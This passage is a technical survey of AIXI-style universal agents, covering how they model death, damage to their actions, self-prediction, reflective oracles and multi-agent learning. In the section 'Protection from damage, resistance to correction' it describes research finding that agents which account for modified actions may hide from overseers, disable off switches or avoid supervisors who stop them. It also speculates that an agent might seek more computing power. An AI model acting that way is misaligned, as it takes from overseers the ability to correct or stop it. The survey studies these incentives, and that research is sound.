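A more familiar way to model death is to give the environment a death state, in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. The designer must choose the reward for this percept. Martin and colleagues prove that if the reward is 0, the death state and the semimeasure loss are equivalent for any agent that maximises expected reward. They take an environment with some loss and add a new percept meaning "dead", which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it appears. They give this percept exactly the missing probability. The probabilities now add up to 1, and every policy keeps its value, because the new terms in the expected-reward sum are all 0 and the old ones are unchanged.

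AIXI can plan around death without a concept of it. If a program stops printing when the anvil lands, the formula adds no further reward from that program, which is the same as adding zeros. This sets the value of death at 0 by default, and whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards.

Martin and colleagues work out the consequences for AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment from the start. If no reward is negative, AIμ avoids every action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes a fatal action as soon as one is available, since death has a value of 0 and any further experience is worth less.

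Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to an agent with a fixed discount schedule. Every policy collects the constant in every cycle, so the ranking of policies stays the same. When there is semimeasure loss, however, the agent collects the constant only while it is alive. Subtracting a constant therefore lowers a policy's value more the longer the agent is likely to survive under that policy.

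### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show the effect in a small environment they call "perilous". The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe, but after action 2 the environment stops with probability ½ before the agent receives the reward. The reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(−t), so the first reward has weight ½, the second ¼, and so on.

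Always taking action 1 is worth 1 × (½ + ¼ + …) = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward in cycle t only if it has survived t tosses of a fair coin, which has probability 2^(−t). That reward adds 2 × 2^(−t) × 2^(−t), and the total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent prefers always taking action 1.

Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the agent prefer the risky policy, although the danger is the same as before. The safe policy now gives a reward of −2 in each cycle and has a value of −2. The risky policy gives −1 for as long as it lasts and has a value of −1 × 1/3 = −1/3.

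A much smaller change is enough. Subtracting c from every reward lowers the value of the safe policy by c but that of the risky one by only c/3, so the two are equal at c = ½. Subtracting 0.6 leaves both rewards positive, at 0.4 and 1.4, but makes the risky policy worth about 0.47 and the safe one only 0.4. This doesn't contradict the theorem about AIμ, which concerns certain death, but it does mean that positive rewards alone won't make an agent careful. Adding 10 to the original rewards would increase the safe policy's advantage, making it worth 11 and the risky one 4.

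Martin and colleagues suggest that engineers could use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, ideally before it became dangerous to people. Engineers would not have to write down a forbidden condition that a clever agent could get around. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a hazard and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself would be hard. A further problem seems to be that the device works only if the agent believes it can die, and a surviving AIXI tends to lose this belief.

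### What survival teaches AIXI

Two environments might be identical except that one has a 1% chance of ending in each cycle and the other never ends. Every cycle that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.99, so after 459 cycles the odds have fallen to a hundredth of their starting value. Even if AIXI began with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the risky environment, it would find the two equally likely after 690 cycles. Only AIXI's death could move the odds the other way, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death.

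Martin and colleagues prove this in general. AIXI's belief in a risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the normalised version, which has the same percepts but no chance of ending. For the actions AIXI actually takes, its estimate of the chance of dying in the next cycle goes to 0, whatever the true chance is. This second result requires the Solomonoff prior and applies only to agents that survive. With a constant 1% risk of death per cycle, only about one agent in a hundred reaches cycle 459, but that agent will be much too confident that it will survive the next cycle.

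In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) consider safe environments, which never end and never give a negative reward. In each cycle, the agent assigns some probability to immediate death, meaning that it receives no percept in the next cycle. They prove that the expected sum of these probabilities over the agent's whole life is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For a weight of 2^(−100), this bound is about 69. However, the agent's confidence that no reward will *ever* be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function.

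None of these results forces AIXI to believe that every action is safe. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will "live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Suppose AIXI controls a robot that can follow a path or jump off a cliff, and the jump is always fatal. If AIXI starts with a strong enough belief that the jump is fatal to stay on the path, it never sees anything that could distinguish a fatal cliff from a harmless one, so that belief keeps its original strength.

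The theorems don't establish whether a robot begins with a similar fear of anvils. That still depends on which programs are shortest, the question disputed earlier.

More exploration would not be a safe way to correct AIXI's beliefs. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that explore enough to eventually act as well as possible from their current situation. This standard is modest because it ignores opportunities they have already lost, yet agents that meet it will be destroyed or incapacitated if the environment makes that possible. AIXI may avoid this outcome because it explores only while it expects exploration to increase its reward.

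### Missing probability as ignorance

A program may stop producing output because it has simulated the crushing of the robot's computer, or because it got stuck in an endless calculation while the robot was still sorting screws. The semimeasure loss adds the probabilities of both cases together. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this total tends to match the chance of death. They suggest that the missing probability may instead represent ignorance, because a program that stops producing output makes no prediction about what comes next.

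Suppose a weather forecast assigns 60% to sunshine and 30% to rain, and leaves 10% unassigned. The forecast represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the unassigned 10% between sunshine and rain, so the chance of sunshine could be anything from 60% to 70%. Wyeth and Hutter value such forecasts with the Choquet integral, which is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives. A bet that pays 10 in sunshine and 2 in rain is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.8, because the unassigned 10% goes to rain, the worse outcome.

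In the perilous environment, the worst outcome depends on which rewards are possible. If they are only 1 and 2, the worst that can follow a stop is a reward of 1 in every later cycle, the same as under the safe policy. The risky policy then gets at least 1 in every cycle and an extra 1 in each cycle it survives, so its value is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this exceeds the standard value because 0 is not a possible reward. Adding 0 to the possible rewards brings the value back to 2/3, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0.

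| Possible rewards | Missing probability read as | Value of always taking 1 | Value of always taking 2 | Preferred policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| −2, −1 | Death | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |
| 1, 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| −2, −1 | Ignorance | −2 | −5/3 | Risky |
| 0, 1, 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| −3, −2, −1 | Ignorance | −2 | −7/3 | Safe |

Under the ignorance reading, subtracting 3 from every reward no longer changes the preferred policy, which depends instead on which rewards the agent considers possible. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings give the same value whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, so AIXI with its usual rewards from 0 to 1 is unaffected. In other cases, assuming the worst can make an agent more reckless, because the worst outcome it can consider is surviving with low rewards.

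The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage. For non-negative goals that meet some mild conditions, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below, getting closer the longer it runs. The value under the death reading can't generally be approximated this way when there are negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter caution that this advantage doesn't directly improve the known methods for approximating AIXI. They also think ignorance itself doesn't justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise the probabilities instead.

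The usual normalisation ignores the programs that have stopped and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. In the perilous environment, this gives the risky policy a value of 2, because the calculation leaves out the risk. Normalisation seems the worst available option for a robot whose computer can break.

Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately make their agent pessimistic. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, for some large L. In one variant, the missing probability is the probability of receiving −L forever. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose, under its prior, from trying anything new.

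Suppose an event has never happened before and takes K bits to describe. Because it is new, some of the programs that fit the agent's history predict disaster when exactly this event occurs. These programs have roughly 2^(−K) of the total weight, so they dominate the agent's expected value if L is large compared with 2^K. Whenever that expected value falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a mentor, who may be a human operator or a trusted program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the reward-maximising part of the agent never triggers the event until a mentor has done so.

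If "an anvil falls on the casing" takes 30 bits to describe, L must be about a billion times 2^C. The robot would then leave the anvil alone because nothing like this has happened before, even if it knew nothing about its own computer. It would be just as averse to beneficial novelties, though, and might never do better than its mentors at a task that required something new. The bound on how often a mentor has to step in also grows in proportion to L. And the agent is uncomputable, so nobody yet knows how well a practical version would do.

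### When the robot does something it did not choose

Damage is harder to represent than death, because a magnet or a burst of radiation may leave a robot running but change what it does. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses an example due to Samuel Alexander, in which a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's processor and makes it misbehave. A naively built AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to "just behave properly".

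AIXI's formula specifies what it does after any history that its own rule could have produced. Radiation leads to histories containing actions that the rule would never have chosen, which researchers call off-policy histories. The usual extension of AIXI accepts such a history as given, updates the weights of the programs, and plans the best course from there. The agent learns from the earlier actions how its environment responds, as if someone else had chosen them, but it learns nothing about what might alter its own future actions.

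Programs gain or lose weight only through the percepts they print, so none can gain weight by predicting that the robot will turn left when it meant to turn right.

The same feature makes AIXI good at learning from other players' mistakes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites Hutter's 2002 proof that if any policy can end up acting optimally after histories produced by another player, AIXI can too. The paper proves that its own agent, AIQI, which predicts its future rewards directly and has no model of the environment, lacks this property. From a bad player's history, AIQI learns what each action is worth if the bad player carries on afterwards. But in a radioactive room the bad player does carry on, and AIXI wrongly plans as if it had taken control permanently.

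For example, suppose a robot run by AIXI can take a shortcut past a strong magnet. At the end of the shortcut, a right turn earns a reward of 1 and a left turn earns nothing, but the magnet reverses the robot's turn 30% of the time. A longer route always earns 0.8. After 100 trips through the shortcut, trying to turn right each time, the robot has turned right about 70 times and left about 30 times. AIXI learns, correctly, that right turns earn 1. Because it plans to turn right next time, it values the shortcut at 1 and prefers it to the longer route, although the shortcut earns only 0.7 on average. More trips won't correct this, because they only confirm that right turns earn 1.

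### Recomputing the intended actions

Wyeth and Hutter devised a version of AIXI that ignores the record of its executed actions. It works out from the percepts alone what its rule would have chosen in each cycle. It computes the first intended action a*₁, uses a*₁ and the percept e₁ to compute a*₂, and so on up to the present. It then updates on the history a*₁e₁a*₂e₂… instead of the history with the executed actions. Wyeth calls this agent hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation.

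In the magnet example, the new history contains 100 intended right turns, of which about 70 earned a reward of 1 and 30 earned nothing. The environments that best predict this history are those where turning right at the magnet succeeds 70% of the time. The agent now values the shortcut at about 0.7 and takes the longer route. AIXI can now learn how its actions are altered as it would learn any other fact about the corridor.

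Let f(a′ | past, a) be the probability that the robot executes a′ when the agent has chosen a, where the past includes earlier percepts and executed actions. Let μ be the environment that receives the executed actions. Together, f and μ form a single environment, μ_f, which takes in the chosen action, alters it according to f, and passes the result to μ. Every sequence of percepts has the same probability when hardened AIXI acts in μ with its actions altered by f as when ordinary AIXI acts in μ_f with its actions unaltered. The two agents therefore have the same expected reward.

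The proof is short. Because the intended actions depend only on the percepts, the probability of a particular sequence of executed actions and percepts is a product with two factors per cycle:

f(a′ₜ | past, a*ₜ) · μ(eₜ | past, a′ₜ).

The sum of these products over all possible executed actions defines μ_f, which takes the intended actions as its input. If computer programs can simulate both f and μ, they can also simulate μ_f, so μ_f is in AIXI's hypothesis class.

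Alteration is therefore as hard for hardened AIXI to deal with as an ordinary environment. The agent has to learn μ_f, with the same weak guarantees that AIXI has elsewhere, and it may die while learning. The theorem also covers only changes that happen after the agent chooses an action and before it performs it. If a magnet erased last week's rewards from the robot's memory, the agent would reconstruct its intentions from a false record, and the theorem would not apply.

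### From a magnet to an anvil

Hardened AIXI can learn from a magnet that harmed it a little, but it cannot learn about anvils this way because an anvil would destroy it. It has to infer from small disturbances what a large one would do.

Suppose that engineers switch on an electromagnet next to the robot's processor 20 times, causing no lasting damage, while the robot watches its arm through a camera. Each time, the arm either moves as commanded or does the opposite. One program models the magnetic field and the processor well enough to predict all 20 results. A second program models each result as a fair coin toss and is 10 bits shorter. The coin-toss program gives the observed results a probability of 2^(−20). The physics program gives them a probability of 1, but because it is longer, its prior weight is 2^(−10) times that of the coin-toss program. The odds are therefore 2^(20 − 10),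 or about 1,000 to 1, in favour of the physics program. If the physics program were 100 bits longer, the engineers would need 110 interventions to reach the same odds.

A program that models the processor can also predict that the agent's choices will stop affecting the arm if an anvil crushes the processor. Hardened AIXI would treat this as a permanent change to its actions and would avoid it if it expected to lose reward. It still would not represent the processor as the thing that does its thinking. It would be like a dualist who avoids blows to the head because he believes a hard enough one would cut his soul off from his body.

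The step from magnets to anvils seems the weakest part of the argument. The rule "when the coil is on, the arm does the opposite" may predict the experiments as well as a model of a processor does, is far shorter, and implies nothing about anvils. To rule out such rules, the engineers would have to vary their interventions, perhaps with heat, low voltage and radiation, until a list of separate rules became longer than a description of the physics behind them. *Anvil Problem* claims only that a careful redefinition of AIXI's off-policy behaviour may fix the problem in practice.

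A good model of the processor should not bring back the danger of despair, in which the agent decides that physics determines its actions and its choices change nothing. When nobody is interfering, the recomputed choices match the arm's movements perfectly, and a program gets them as input without having to be longer. A program that simulated the processor instead would have to predict every choice to do as well, and no program can do this for AIXI itself. The programs that predict best should therefore use the agent's choices when the processor is working properly and physics when it is not. This argument is informal, and it is less reassuring for a computable approximation, whose choices a program can simulate.

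### Protection from damage, resistance to correction

Practical learning algorithms also differ in how they respond to altered actions. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended Markov decision processes so that an action can be changed after the policy chooses it. They showed that algorithms that behave the same way without such changes can behave differently with them.

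Q-learning values each next state by the best action available there, even if something else will choose the action. It converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever altered its actions, so it doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself. In this respect, it resembles the usual extension of AIXI. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, so they search for the best policy given the alterations. The version of Sarsa that learns from the executed actions also takes the alterations into account and has an incentive to seek states where they do less harm. Langlois and Everitt's experiments with these algorithms were consistent with their analysis.

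An agent that pays attention to alterations may not distinguish radiation from a supervisor, since both change what it does and may lower its reward. Langlois and Everitt warn that such an agent may hide from its overseer or disable an off switch in advance, whereas Q-learning has no such incentive. Hardened AIXI presumably has the same fault, because a supervisor who overrides its actions is part of f. It would then have a reason to avoid a person who stops it from taking a high-reward action, just as it would avoid the radioactive room.

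### Approximations and upgrades

A real machine can't compute AIXI's intended actions exactly. It would have to estimate them, and its estimates might improve as it gained time or computing power. If it recomputed last month's choices with this month's better estimates, some would differ from what it did. Its old mistakes would look as if something outside had altered its actions. It might conclude that more computing power prevents such alterations, and start seeking it. Nobody has proved that this would happen, and the estimates may change too erratically for the agent to learn any such pattern. Recomputing also takes a lot of computation, since by cycle t the agent has about t choices to work out again.

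Computing can have physical effects. In the Heating Up game, which Nate Soares proposed as a criticism of AIXI, an agent may take one of ten prizes from a box. It could get all ten by reversing a hash, which takes a very long calculation, but the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI is not equipped for this game because it doesn't model its decisions as computed by hardware. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own calculations would learn from experience what tends to accompany them, including heat. He thinks a better example is one where the heat makes the processor take actions the agent did not intend. Ordinary AIXI would never learn to predict this, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them.

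Upgrades remain a problem even for hardened AIXI. The function f describes how an executed action can differ from the chosen one, so it can represent a processor that has become unreliable. A faster processor would improve the choice itself, which f cannot express. An approximation of AIXI might notice that more computing power has usually brought more reward and extrapolate the trend, but it would still have difficulty predicting what a much more capable version of itself would do, especially if that version upgraded itself again. Wyeth no longer thinks that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing power, because an agent that can already compute everything would gain nothing from more computing power.

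## Agents that predict their own actions

A robot's movements are events in the world, so an embedded agent could try to predict them along with its percepts. AIXI does not do this, because its environment programs predict only percepts. Several AIXI-like agents drop this restriction and learn about their own behaviour from their history. The main difficulty is that AIXI is too powerful to be among the things it can learn about.

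### The computability gap

Every environment in AIXI's hypothesis class has a program that approximates its probabilities from below, getting closer the longer it runs. AIXI's actions are harder to compute. Leike and Hutter showed that no program can approximate the original AIXI's actions, even in the limit, so the class contains no program that acts as AIXI does.

The same gap appears in pure prediction. No program can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities. If one could, a slightly longer program could print whichever of 0 and 1 had the lower probability at each step, and Solomonoff's predictor would give every symbol in that sequence a probability of at most ½. This would contradict the predictor's error bound, which allows only finitely many such steps on any sequence that a program can print.

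More computing power doesn't bring a predictor into its own hypothesis class. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) point out in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that a predictor that runs every program must not get stuck when one of them loops. It therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will stop. But a halting oracle covers only ordinary programs, and a predictor that uses one is no longer ordinary. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this happens with every deterministic oracle. A stronger oracle makes the old predictor computable, but it also enlarges the hypothesis class, and the best predictor for the larger class is again outside that class.

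Most theorems about learning assume that the prior gives some positive probability to the process that produces the data. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. An AIXI agent trying to learn its own behaviour would not meet the condition. Neither would two AIXI agents playing against each other, since each is part of the other's environment.

### One sequence for actions and percepts

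The most direct repair is to ignore the gap and predict everything anyway. Wyeth and Hutter analyse an agent of this kind, called joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's prior ξ to the whole history, so its programs print actions as well as percepts. After a history h and an action a, the probability of the next percept e is

ξ(e | h a) = ξ(h a e) / ξ(h a).

Joint AIXI plans with these probabilities much as AIXI does, but its programs gain weight by predicting both the agent's percepts and its actions, including the action it is currently considering.

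Suppose a robot can open a left or a right shutter, and two programs have equal weight. Under the "sunny" program, the robot opens the left shutter 90% of the time and gets a reward of 1 whichever shutter it opens. Under the "cloudy" program, it opens the left shutter 10% of the time and always gets 0. AIXI would value both shutters at 0.5. For joint AIXI, opening the left shutter raises the sunny program's weight to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so it values the left shutter at 0.9 and the right one at 0.1. It therefore opens the left shutter, even though its choice doesn't affect the weather.

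Decision theorists call this evidential choice, because the agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal choice considers only the action's effects. In the shutter example, evidential choice looks like superstition, but the superstition should fade. Once the robot opens the left shutter every day, it does so on cloudy days too, so it gives less weight to the program that predicted this would be rare.

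A more serious question is whether joint AIXI can learn how the world responds to its actions. Wyeth and Hutter test this in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. Adapting a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they prove that joint AIXI's predictor fails to learn this rule on some sequence of actions. An adversary constructs the sequence by using the predictor's own probabilities to pick actions so that, at infinitely many steps, the predictor gives the correct reward a probability well below 1.

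AIXI's predictor cannot fail like this. If the copying rule takes 20 bits, its program starts with a weight of 2^(−20) and predicts every reward correctly. The probability that AIXI's predictor assigns to the whole sequence of rewards therefore never falls below about one in a million, which forces its later predictions towards certainty. In joint AIXI, the same rule has to be part of a program that also predicts the actions, and no program can predict the adversary's actions.

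Normalisation fixes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. The original shortfall was therefore missing probability, the semimeasure loss that Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death. At a bad step, the predictor might assign 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving the remaining 0.39 unassigned. Normalisation raises the 0.6 to 0.98. Under Martin and colleagues' interpretation, an unnormalised joint AIXI would repeatedly predict a significant chance of dying in a harmless game.

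Neither theorem shows what joint AIXI would do if it chose its own actions. The negative result needs an adversary. If an agent in the copying game chose 1 every time, any version of Solomonoff's predictor would quickly learn the sequence. The positive result covers only deterministic environments and gives no useful rate of convergence, and good predictions about the actions taken so far don't guarantee good choices. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. They think the technical trouble vindicates Hutter's original decision to treat actions as input.

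### Self-AIXI and the swimmer

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, keep beliefs about the agent and beliefs about the world apart. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture of environments ξ and a second mixture ζ of policies it might be following. ζ learns from the agent's past actions as ξ learns from its percepts: a policy that gave the latest action a high probability gains weight. In each cycle, the agent takes

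a = arg max_a Q(h, a),

where Q(h, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a now and ζ supplies all its later actions. AIXI plans its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts them and optimises only the next one.

Practical systems such as DeepMind's MuZero search ahead for good moves and then train a network to predict the moves the search found, so that later searches start from a better guess. Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of this technique. Self-AIXI drops the search and relies on the learned prediction. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied with it in two.

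An example that Wyeth credits to a researcher known as Diffractor shows how the method works and how it can get stuck. An agent on an island can stay, which is worth 0.5, or jump into the sea. Once in the water, it can swim to a better island, worth 1, or sink, worth 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, but Self-AIXI has to predict what it will do in the water. If ζ gives swimming a probability of 0.6, jumping is worth 0.6, so the agent jumps. It then swims, because swimming is worth more than sinking. This raises the probability ζ gives to swimming, which makes jumping worth even more the next time. But if ζ starts at 0.4, jumping is worth only 0.4, so the agent stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum.

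Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but their assumptions exclude cases like this one. They assume that the class of policies Self-AIXI considers includes its own policy, which is the grain of truth condition applied to the self, but they did not construct such a class. They also assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on how much its shortfall can grow after actions it would not normally take. Wyeth objects that this essentially assumes the conclusion, since it amounts to knowing that the agent would swim if it ever jumped. Kim and Lee have since proved, without the ad hoc assumptions, that Self-AIXI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal. They developed the method for their own agent, AIQI, which takes a random action in a small share of cycles. Random actions would eventually get a swimmer off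 the beach, but they would also sometimes make it sink.

### An oracle that can toss a coin

An agent's hypothesis class can contain the agent's own policy only if it includes something as powerful as the agent. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way to do this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). They were interested in game theory, which lists the players separately from the rest of the world, although real players are "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". An agent that treats other players as ordinary parts of its environment must be able to reason about machines that are also reasoning about it.

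A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about randomised programs, which may themselves consult the oracle. Each question is whether a program T outputs 1 on an input x with a probability greater than a number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

This last rule avoids a version of the liar paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". An oracle that always gives the same answer would be wrong, because "yes" makes the program always output 0 and "no" makes it always output 1. Suppose instead that the oracle returns "yes" with probability q, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below ½, then 1 − q is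 above ½, and the oracle should always have returned "yes". If q is above ½, it should always have returned "no". Only q = ½ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle also assigns output probabilities to programs that might never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats its probability of outputting 1 as some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.7. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so a reflective agent has no semimeasure loss with which to represent death. It has to use the equivalent death state with zero reward instead.

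An agent can extract precise probabilities from these yes-or-no answers by repeatedly halving the interval in which the probability lies. Twenty queries narrow it down to about a millionth. The agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) build a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two actions. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the agent takes the first action. Exact ties were one of the obstacles to computing AIXI, but they cause no trouble here because the oracle may answer at random and both actions are equally good.

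The resulting agent is a program with access to the oracle, and its hypothesis class contains the environments that such programs can compute. The class therefore includes environments that contain the agent or others like it, which closes the computability gap.

Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle, because the randomness in its answers obscures too much information. They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce approximations that converge to it. The program numbers all possible queries. At stage k, it searches for answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), that are consistent with running each of the programs in those queries for k steps. If it cannot extend its earlier answers consistently, it revises them. It revises each answer only finitely often, so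 the answers converge.

This gives the reflective agent an "anytime algorithm", which can be stopped at any moment for a provisional answer. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an advantage over the original AIXI, which has no such algorithm. However, nobody can tell from a provisional answer whether it is close to the final one, and the theorem puts no limit on how long the program may need.

Kusum has shown that a reflective predictor also learns the copying game that can defeat joint AIXI's predictor. The proof uses the reflective predictor's ability to consider hypotheses that contain its own forecasts. One such hypothesis uses the predictor's own forecasts for the actions and says that every reward copies the action before it. This hypothesis does as well as the predictor on the actions and is always right about the rewards. Because it belongs to the hypothesis class, the predictor can fall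 behind it only by a bounded amount.

The bound resembles Solomonoff's. If a rule takes K bits to describe, the expected sum of the squared errors on the steps it covers is at most ½ · ln 2 · (K + C), where C is a constant. With K + C = 100, at most 138 rewards in the copying game can have an error above ½, however an adversary chooses the actions. The result extends to probabilistic rules, such as "the reward copies the action 70% of the time". It is still an open question whether the normalised ordinary predictor can learn rules of this kind.

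### When each player is in the other's hypothesis class

Before reflective oracles, researchers knew only small examples of players with a grain of truth about one another. One comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. It uses the class of policies that cooperate until some round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies it faces, its best reply is also in the class. But if tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added to the class, the best reply is no longer in it.

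*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing policy doesn't solve the problem. If player 1's best policy is missing from player 2's hypotheses, player 2 can add it, but this changes player 2's beliefs and therefore its own best policy. That new policy may now be missing from player 1's hypotheses, and adding it changes player 1's best policy again. The players need a class of policies that already contains the best replies to every belief about its members. The policies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle form such a class.

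But a grain of truth does not guarantee good play. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, in which player 1 wins if two coins show the same side and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails for ever, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing its play. But each starts with a strong belief that departing from its routine will bring zero reward for ever. Winning even a third of the rounds seems better than that, so neither player ever tests the belief.

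Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. The agent picks one environment at random, in proportion to its current weight, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. If all the players do this, the probability that each is within ε of its best reply goes to 1, even if they don't know at first what game they are playing or that anyone else is in it. They are then close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Thompson sampling works because it explores, but this much exploration can destroy the agent in a world with anvils.

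Players who know the rules and repeat the same game forever do not need the extra exploration. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that ordinary Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium in this case, which they say the 2016 paper did not handle fully correctly. They also provide a rich class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues lacked such a class.

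Their results assume that all the players consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, since the rules leave some freedom over ties and programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate agents share one, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is much easier to accept for one agent predicting itself. That agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world, even if the world doesn't contain an oracle.

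### Learning not to trust one's later actions

Wyeth combined these ideas in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It predicts actions and percepts as one sequence, like joint AIXI, but uses a reflective oracle to do so. It optimises only its next action and predicts its later ones, as Self-AIXI does. Wyeth describes its decision rule as action evidential decision theory, because the rule treats the action under consideration as evidence about everything that follows.

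Unlike hardened AIXI, this agent can deal with the magnet in the corridor without reconstructing its intentions. Its history shows that it has turned right on only about 70% of its trips through the shortcut, so it predicts the same chance of turning right on the next trip and takes the longer route. It still mishandles a magnet that always reverses its turns. Its history records only the turns it actually made, and right turns earned the reward, so it keeps choosing right and turning left. Hardened AIXI would learn to choose left. Wyeth thinks choosing right is reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to take if it has control.

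Because this agent can doubt its later actions, it also stays on the beach in the swimming example. An agent that assumes it will carry out its plans would jump and swim, but it would also walk back into the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

He tried to show that a moderate amount of self-trust is enough. His proposed theorem was that if the agent gives a high enough probability to the true environment combined with its own policy, its choices will be close to optimal. He added a note to the post saying that the proof is broken because the agent may undervalue actions it would not normally take, which is also the problem in the swimmer example. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

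Wyeth shows that with reflective oracles, the joint predictor and the combination of Self-AIXI's two mixtures give any history the same probability up to a constant factor. So an agent that starts with either a joint belief or separate beliefs about itself and the world can learn whether the two are connected, though the starting point affects how much evidence this takes.

It is less clear what happens if such an agent reads its own source code. The agent could become nearly certain of its next action, and would then have to value the alternatives by supposing it takes them, though it considers them very unlikely. The calculation never divides by zero, because the predictor gives every finite history a positive probability. But the value of an action with a probability of one in a billion may depend on very strange hypotheses, and Wyeth leaves this as an open problem.

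### Universes and twins

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with universes. An environment program takes the agent's actions as input, whereas a universe program produces both the actions and the percepts, and includes how the agent learns. Their embedded agent has a prior over universes, updates it on everything that happens, and uses the result to choose its actions. The prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the true universe, which includes the agent. As an alternative to reflective oracles, they construct a predictor that meets this condition, the Reflective Universal Inductor. Its hypotheses can include universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

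An agent with beliefs about whole universes can notice that another agent resembles it. Suppose a robot's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. If a program for the universe had to describe each robot separately, the prior probability that a second robot ran the same program would be about 2^(−1000). But the instruction "use the first robot's program again" might take only 20 bits, which makes the probability about one in a million. Suppose also that if the robots run different programs, the second has an even chance of matching the first's choice in each test. Twenty matches in a row would then make it about as likely as not that they run the same program. Meulemans and colleagues prove in general that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

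The twin prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters for action. Two copies of the same agent play once, without communicating. The payoffs are illustrative, and each entry is the agent's own payoff.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

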